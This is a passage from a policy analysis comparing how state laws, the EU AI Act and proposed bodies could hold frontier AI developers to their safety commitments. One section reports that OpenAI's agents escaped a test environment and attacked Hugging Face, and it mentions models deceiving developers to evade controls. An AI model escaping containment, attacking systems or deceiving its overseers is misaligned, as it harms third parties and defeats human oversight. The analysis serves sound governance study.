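| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
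| Must publish | Framework and a report on each new frontier model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of training data, while most safety documents go to the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code sets at 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
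| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The maximum European fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about a release date. But European law is less useful to campaigners, because a company can comply while publishing only a summary of its safety work, and sometimes without publishing even that.

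### How the laws compare with the Seoul text

| Seoul promise | American state laws | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| I: assess risks before deployment | Follow the framework's assessment process and publish a summary | Required |
| II: set risk thresholds | The framework describes them, and the company chooses them | The company sets them under the code |
| III: keep risks below the thresholds | The framework describes the safeguards | Required |
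| IV: withhold a model that is too dangerous | No general duty | In the code |
| V and VI: invest, and assign responsibility | The framework describes internal governance | In the code |
| VII: be open about implementation | A report by the day of deployment, and reasons for any change to the framework within 30 days | Mostly to the Commission |
| VIII: explain the role of outsiders | The report on each new model covers this | The code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |

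The state laws would have settled some of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could say that the Seoul text had no deadline for a safety report, but SB 53 has one. The law also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google said it released experimental versions to collect feedback, so it might have claimed that exception, but the claim would be hard to defend for a product offered free to everyone. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and the model was above the computing threshold, a model card 22 days late would probably have been a violation.

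SB 53 also replaces the Seoul definition of frontier AI with a fixed amount of computing power. Under the Seoul definition, OpenAI could say that GPT-4.1 was not advanced enough to need a report. The new definition is clearer, but outsiders often can't tell how much computing power a company used. The law does less to settle disputes like the one over Gemini 3 Deep Think. It requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

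Unfinished tests are harder for outsiders to notice than missing reports. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who assess safety risks from retaliation if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report violations internally.

The most important omission is paragraph IV. No state requires a developer to withhold a model it cannot make safe, unless the developer's own framework includes that promise. The state laws probably also don't cover most of the eight Seoul signatories that had published no framework by December 2025, because few of them are likely to have trained a model above the computing threshold. The EU's threshold is lower, so its rules are more likely to cover Mistral, which has signed the code.

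### xAI's framework of December 2025

xAI published its first full framework six months after the Seoul deadline. It was on time for California's. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, declares that it "complies with" SB 53, which took effect two days later. In it, xAI reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk and covers several subjects on the statutory list, including technical standards and the risks of using models internally.

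xAI may be more likely to meet deadlines that are backed by law, but its December framework is weak evidence of this. The company already had its August framework to work from, so the December version needed less effort. By then the EU's duties had also begun to apply, and xAI had promised to follow the safety chapter of the European code. One company's record on two deadlines is too little evidence to separate these causes. The date also shows only that xAI produced a document on time, and the declaration of compliance is the company's own.

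The wording leaves xAI a lot of freedom. xAI kept the 50% limit on the MASK test but, as in August, says it "may utilize" its thresholds. It also lists information it "may publish". If it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "may" notify the police or shut a system down. It says it is conceivable that the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

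If xAI again released a model that exceeded the MASK limit, as it did with Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, California's attorney general could cite the limit, and xAI could respond with the sentence about benefits. The only example xAI gives of a release justified by its benefits is a hacking model given to trusted defenders, which would do little to support the release of an ordinary product. Still, the state would have to win a dispute over the meaning of xAI's own wording before it could collect $1 million.

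### The first allegations under SB 53

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint, described earlier, was about missing safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, and SB 53 made it an allegation of unlawful conduct. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

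OpenAI argued that the rule did not apply because this model could not work on its own for long periods, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its internal safety group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the case embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", and be honest about it.

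Unlike the Seoul commitments, which gave nobody the power to rule on this disagreement, SB 53 lets a court decide it, but only if the attorney general sues. The attorney general's office told Fortune it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The group made a second allegation in September 2026, after OpenAI released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. This allegation should be easier to resolve than the first, because a court would have to decide whether OpenAI had made the commitment and whether the documents existed, not how independently a model can work.

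*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, when OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or a disaster that harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. According to the State Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake.

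OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Without waiting for an amendment, attorneys general from several states sent OpenAI a joint letter on 4 August, which said the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

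In November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). States could bring deception and public nuisance claims long before any of them had a law on frontier AI.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, uses a three-part test for deception. A company must have made a statement, left something out or done something that is likely to mislead consumers. Consumers' interpretation of it must have been reasonable. It must also have been material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

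The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies no law required them to write. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can get an order and then seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

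In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic thought the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not show that either company deceived anyone.

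States have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", but relies more on advertisements that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for everyday decisions. Florida alleges that ChatGPT was neither, and that the advertisements did not mention that it makes mistakes. The state asks the court to stop the practices and hold Altman personally liable.

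The Seoul commitments would be harder to use in such a case, because the companies made them to governments. A state would have to show that ordinary customers knew about the commitments, or about advertising based on them, and cared. "We will assess risks as appropriate" is also hard to prove false. The state would usually need evidence that the company never meant to keep its promise, or went on repeating it after deciding not to keep it, because breaking a promise about the future does not by itself make the promise deceptive. Contract law offers little help, since the companies called the commitments voluntary from the start.

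A specific statement about the past or present makes a much better legal case. If a company says it finished testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, its internal records can show whether it did. Regulators can therefore use companies' answers to journalists, which are often more precise than the original pledge.

SB 53 removes one of these difficulties by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, whether or not any consumer relied on them. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which could protect a spokesperson who makes an honest mistake, as Google's may have done about Deep Think.

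### Investors and environmental claims

Shareholders can sue a listed company over a false statement that inflated its share price. They generally have to prove that the statement was false and important to investors, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over false statements in its registration documents without proving that the company knew they were false.

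American courts often dismiss claims based on general statements, such as a commitment to high standards, because reasonable investors don't rely on such statements. They are more receptive when a company's statements can be checked. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, partly by publishing false accident figures. The case settled for $265 million. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be publishing a false test result.

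Investors also have to show a loss, and a broken safety promise may not cause one. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices when companies missed their climate targets. If the market reacted just as little to a late safety report, shareholders would have nothing to recover. Massey's shareholders had a case because they lost money after the mine exploded.

Courts have been somewhat more willing to act on vague environmental claims. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court found that the airline KLM had misled consumers with most of the advertising claims campaigners challenged, partly because the claims about sustainable flying were too vague. The court did not order KLM to publish a correction. That August an appeals court in Washington, DC, let a case against Coca-Cola continue, holding that aspirational statements about sustainability could mislead consumers. In October 2025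 a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to remove claims about becoming carbon neutral by 2050.

These rulings suggest that vague wording does not always protect a company, particularly when it uses a promise to sell something. But the usual result was a change in advertising. A similar ruling against an AI developer might make it stop mentioning its Seoul commitments to customers, but would not make it keep them.

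### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company that can be sued over a promise has a reason to promise less, and Anthropic seems to have responded this way to SB 53. When the law was about to take effect, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the promise to pause. Anthropic had endorsed the law but did not use that policy to comply with it. According to Gallagher, the company published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its detailed promises therefore stayed voluntary, and the document the state can enforce contains few promises.

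Gallagher's employer, The Midas Project, campaigns against this kind of conduct. A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic wanted to keep experimenting with its main policy without risking a lawsuit over every revision. The separation also has limits, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic would therefore violate SB 53 if it falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, even though breaking that policy doesn't itself violate the law.

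The online platforms did something similar when they dropped almost a third of their promised measures on disinformation before European audits began. Audits do not prevent this either. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

Some of what companies cut this way may be no great loss. A narrow promise that a company keeps can do the public more good than a broad one it ignores, and when lawyers remove vague wording, the rest is easier to enforce. Cutting is most dangerous when a promise is expensive to keep, above all the promise to withhold a model. The three state laws let a company leave that promise out of its framework, but can penalise one that includes it and then breaks it.

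## Proposals for holding developers to future summit commitments

The new laws leave gaps, so researchers, companies and governments have proposed other ways to hold developers to future summit commitments. The proposals range from a small office that keeps a list of pledges to a regulator that could block a model from the American market. Most contain a fair amount of detail about who would examine a company but very little about what would happen if it broke a commitment.

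For example, a large developer might release a frontier model to the public on 1 March and publish its safety report on 22 March, roughly as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This delay would probably violate SB 53, but it would not clearly breach the Seoul text.

### A permanent staff for the summits

The least demanding proposals would have someone track old promises from one summit to the next. In January 2025, weeks before the deadline for safety frameworks, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended a small permanent core staff, to which each host would add its own team. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits, partly to "track progress on prior summit commitments". The previous, current and next hosts would work together, and participants would choose each host two years ahead.

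A committee of leading AI countries would set the agenda on advanced AI, so it would come closest to judging whether developers had kept their commitments. The memo suggests 15 countries and the European Union as possible members, which would include the home government of every Seoul signatory. No single summit host can offer that coverage. But the recommendations don't give the committee power to demand documents from companies or penalize them. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers, so they could be present while governments discussed their record.

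The memo rates a fully independent secretariat as the best option for tracking commitments, but recommends the lighter version. An independent body would require long negotiations and steady funding, and some governments might not trust the organisation that housed it (China, for example, is not a member of the OECD). The memo also raises the main objection to any permanent structure, that leaders attend these summits partly because the host can shape them, so too many rules could drive leaders away. In response, the memo proposes starting small and adding staff and duties as the need becomes clear.

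This makes sense for logistics, but I would expect it to work badly for tracking.

A small staff that depended on each host's goodwill would find it awkward to report on that host's companies. The United Arab Emirates, which hosts the 2028 summit, is home to the Technology Innovation Institute, one of the eight signatories that had no framework by December 2025.

Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, and again called for a more durable secretariat. Governments have announced the hosts through 2028, so India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could already work together in the way the first memo proposed.

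### Outside trackers and the requests for Geneva

Independent organizations can track summit commitments without governments' permission. In *Building Momentum*, published after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised to follow progress on past and future commitments and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". Partnership on AI is a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. It planned to discuss what the summits had achieved at two UN gatherings in 2026, but did not say who would grade the companies, how they would be graded, or what would happen after a bad grade.

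The organisation's closeness to the industry may make it hesitate to say that a company broke a promise. It works with companies every day, and speakers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind took part in its New Delhi event. But companies may answer its questions when they would ignore a campaign group's.

Even a blunt tracker has limits. The Midas Project's poor grades had little visible effect on the companies with no framework.

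Contributors to a consultation on Switzerland's June 2027 summit made similar requests. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) collects views from 52 written submissions and an April 2026 roundtable that two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. Contributors were frustrated that summits produce principles that are not implemented, and they asked for templates for audits and transparency. The report recommends a small number of practical results "backed by a credible follow-up mechanism". It does not present the consultation as a representative survey.

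A shared template could make late reports easier to spot if it included the release date and the date of each test. But the contributors cared most about open infrastructure, AI literacy, human rights and the military use of AI, and much less about frontier developers' safety promises. Several wanted Switzerland to offer "proof of implementation" rather than the debate other hosts had offered. The organisers could apply that idea to the Seoul commitments with almost no effort by asking all 20 companies for their current frameworks before the summit and publishing a list of those that replied.

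### A common questionnaire

The G7 already has a standard reporting system. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a questionnaire on how developers follow the code of conduct that the G7 produced through its Hiroshima Process in 2023. Companies describe how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among about 20 organisations that took part in the first round.

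Participation is voluntary. Companies write their own answers, which nobody independently audits, and they face no penalty for a poor one. The answers also describe a company's general practice, so a developer could truthfully write that it publishes model cards without mentioning that it published one three weeks late. The European disinformation code had the same weakness, and better templates did not fix it.

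The best argument for the questionnaire is that every company receives the same questions, which makes evasive answers easier to notice. It also produces specific written statements about current conduct, which consumer regulators can use more easily than a promise to assess risks "as appropriate".

### Hassabis's plan for testing before release

In July 2026, less than a year after parliamentarians addressed their letter to him, Hassabis proposed a body that could see models before the public does, which none of the proposals above would allow. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* bases this body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of a government agency. Industry would pay most of the cost, and the board would include independent technical experts.

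The process would have four steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model.
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
4. Developers take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

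Exclusion from the American market would be a far harsher penalty than anything in the Seoul text or the state laws. Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

Under the benchmarks, OpenAI could not have decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", and the body would know from its own work which tests a model had undergone before launch. The body might have received Gemini 2.5 Pro as early as 23 February 2025, a month before the public did. However, "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that shared its model the day before launch would also comply.

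The plan does surprisingly little about model cards. Frontier developers would "be encouraged" to publish them, and publication would apparently remain voluntary even after testing became compulsory. Hassabis was then running the company at the centre of the best-documented complaint about a late model card, so he is very unlikely to have overlooked the subject.

Compulsory testing might still reduce late reports indirectly. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company finishes its model three weeks before its safety report and earns $10 million for each week of early release. If it had to submit the finished model for 30 days of testing, the report would be ready nine days before the model could go on sale, and the company would gain nothing by publishing late. But the wait would cost it about $43 million in sales, which gives developers a good reason to lobby for a shorter testing period.

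### Who would trust the body

Hassabis' proposal had unusually wide support at first. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had briefed the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials before publishing it, and wanted the body running by the end of the year. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had praised it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporting outside testing and a body able to limit access to dangerous models.

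The companies' agreement is also a reason for suspicion. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compared industry funding to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. They also pointed out that evaluators currently see only what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. They thought allied governments would be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as an international authority.

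One proposal would separate funding from evaluation. Public or charitable funds would pay for writing the standards, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit to several years of both funding and access, including access to models they use only internally, "so that neither can be quietly withdrawn". Anthropic's decision to launch Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI shows why the access commitment matters.

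Nguyen and colleagues also propose certifying a company's testing process and its continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. This makes sense technically, but outside certification did not detectably reduce the chemical industry's pollution. A certifier might well approve a company whose procedures looked excellent even if its reports were repeatedly three weeks late.

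### From a finding to a penalty

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) calls enforcement "the least developed component" of these plans and develops it further than the others do. Membership in its AI version of FINRA would be compulsory for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Examiners, working separately from the staff who design the tests, would audit a developer's practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

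If an examiner found a possible violation and the company disputed it, they would first try to reach a settlement that fixed the problem. Formal hearings would be rare. A company that lost a hearing could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising government agency, and finally to a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The agency would handle major violations and could impose large fines or suspend a model already on sale.

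To keep companies from capturing the body, independent members would outnumber industry members on its board, as they do 12 to 10 at FINRA. Both groups would have to approve new independent members. The agency could write a necessary rule if the body refused to, and could punish companies directly if the body failed to.

Thomas also expects companies to want enforcement, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and some company always benefits when a rival has to comply. That is plausible, but the same motive could lead a company to use complaints to slow a competitor's launch. The preference for settlements also has a drawback. Thomas does not say whether they would be public, and a private settlement over a late report would leave customers no better informed.

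The full design needs an act of Congress, partly because competition law limits what rivals may do to each other. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from those limits, and that federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that met the standards. The second idea resembles the soy moratorium, which buyers enforced by refusing to buy.

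### The companies go ahead alone

The government soon had no part in the plan. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body without government oversight, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relaying reporting by The Information). OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

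Not every developer wanted a standards body. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against it. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg's alternative, the White House accord, had six signatures.

The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification could supply the rules on auditors that the accord lacks. But the companies are supposed to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the authority may not exist until weeks or months later.

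Its enforcement powers are still undefined and would be hard to acquire. Without a law, it cannot make Meta or xAI join, examine a company that refuses access, or safely punish a competitor. Unlike the American nuclear industry's association, it would have no regulator to back it. Stan notes that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI days before. However, the three companies can start without waiting for Congress, and legislators might later adopt their standards, much as California based its law on companies' existing frameworks.

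At the G7 summit in Evian in June, Hassabis asked leaders for a standards body led by the United States. In July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised them to accept, on condition that governments and civil society took part and that the standards were binding. It argued that voluntary compliance would make the result "only a suggestion, not a standard".

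It offered two models from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and blacklists countries that ignore them. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

The blacklist would work poorly for AI because it lists countries. If Google published a report late, the equivalent response would be to blacklist the United States for failing to police Google, and no G7 government is likely to propose that. The Basel model is more realistic, since governments would agree on one rule and each would enforce it at home. But it works only where a government is willing to give a regulator the power to enforce the rule, and Britain's business secretary rejected a compulsory testing law in December.

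### Agreements between governments

Britain wants an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, two of which bear directly on the late report. One is that developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. The other is that independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.

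The announcement does not say who would choose the experts, what they could demand to see, or what would happen to a company that refused. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, but it had earlier written in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to reach this agreement before passing its own law, so British regulators would at first have no new power to enforce the Compact.

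One advantage of the G20 over the AI summits is that its members include the home governments of 18 of the 20 Seoul signatories, all except the two Emirati companies. Unlike Britain, those governments have legal power over the developers.

The same fact is the plan's main difficulty. Britain needs the United States and China on board, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues, and an American official rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi. Burnham could reply that the Compact need not create a global authority. Each government could question its own companies and report the answers to the others. The White House has already shown through its accord that it is willing to set deadlines for American developers.

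A treaty would go further, binding the countries that ratified it and requiring them to impose its rules on companies through national law. Alongside its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. There is no draft yet, so it is undecided who would judge compliance, what evidence they could see and what the penalty would be. The usual objection is that treaties take years and that the countries with the most important developers may stay out. In response, the committee proposes pursuing a convention together with domestic laws, since it thinks neither would be enough alone.

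On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres proposed a tighter schedule, calling for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN could represent far more countries than a summit or the G20. But Velasco and colleagues had warned in their 2025 memo that a group with universal membership would find it harder to agree on anything concrete. Guterres also left the design of the oversight to governments.

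### The late report under each design

The table applies the proposals to the invented company that released its model on 1 March and its report on 22 March.

| Design | Would anyone find a breach? | How soon? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit secretariat | Only if the new pledge sets a date for reports | Probably at the next interim meeting, months later | Publicity |
| Partnership on AI's tracker | Only if the new pledge sets a date | Whenever it publishes its results | Publicity |
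| G7 questionnaire | No | Never | None |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | No, because model cards are only encouraged | Never | None |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Not for the late report, though it could stop a model that had not passed its tests | Before 1 March, for the tests | Exclusion from the American market |
| Thomas's regulator | Yes, if its rules require a report by the day of release | From 1 March, but later if the company appeals | Closer monitoring or extra tests, with fines for major violations |
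| Companies' Standards Authority | Unknown until it publishes its rules | Not before it opens, perhaps in early 2027 | Not yet defined |
| Binding standards, as Brookings proposes | Yes, if the standards cover reports and a national regulator enforces them | Depends on the regulator | National penalties |
| Manchester Compact | Not under the four guardrails alone | Not before a text exists | None announced |
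| Global convention or UN framework | Unknown | Unlikely before late 2027 | Unknown |

Thomas's regulator has the most complete route from a broken rule to a penalty, but it also requires the most from Congress. A much smaller change would work nearly as well for the late report alone. If the next pledge required a company to publish its safety report no later than the day the public can first use the model, any tracker could announce a breach on 1 March without special access. The pledge would also have to list what the report must contain, or a company could meet the deadline with a page of generalities.

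A fixed date could also encourage hurried or unfinished tests. If the company released its report on time, on 1 March, but had skipped half the tests for dangerous abilities, the trackers and the questionnaire would still record a success. Hassabis's body would probably discover that the model had not been fully tested, and Thomas's examiners could compare the report with the company's internal records.

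A body with that access and the power to act on it is unlikely to exist by the Geneva summit in June 2027. A sentence setting the date could be ready by then, since it requires only the companies' agreement and a host willing to ask for it.
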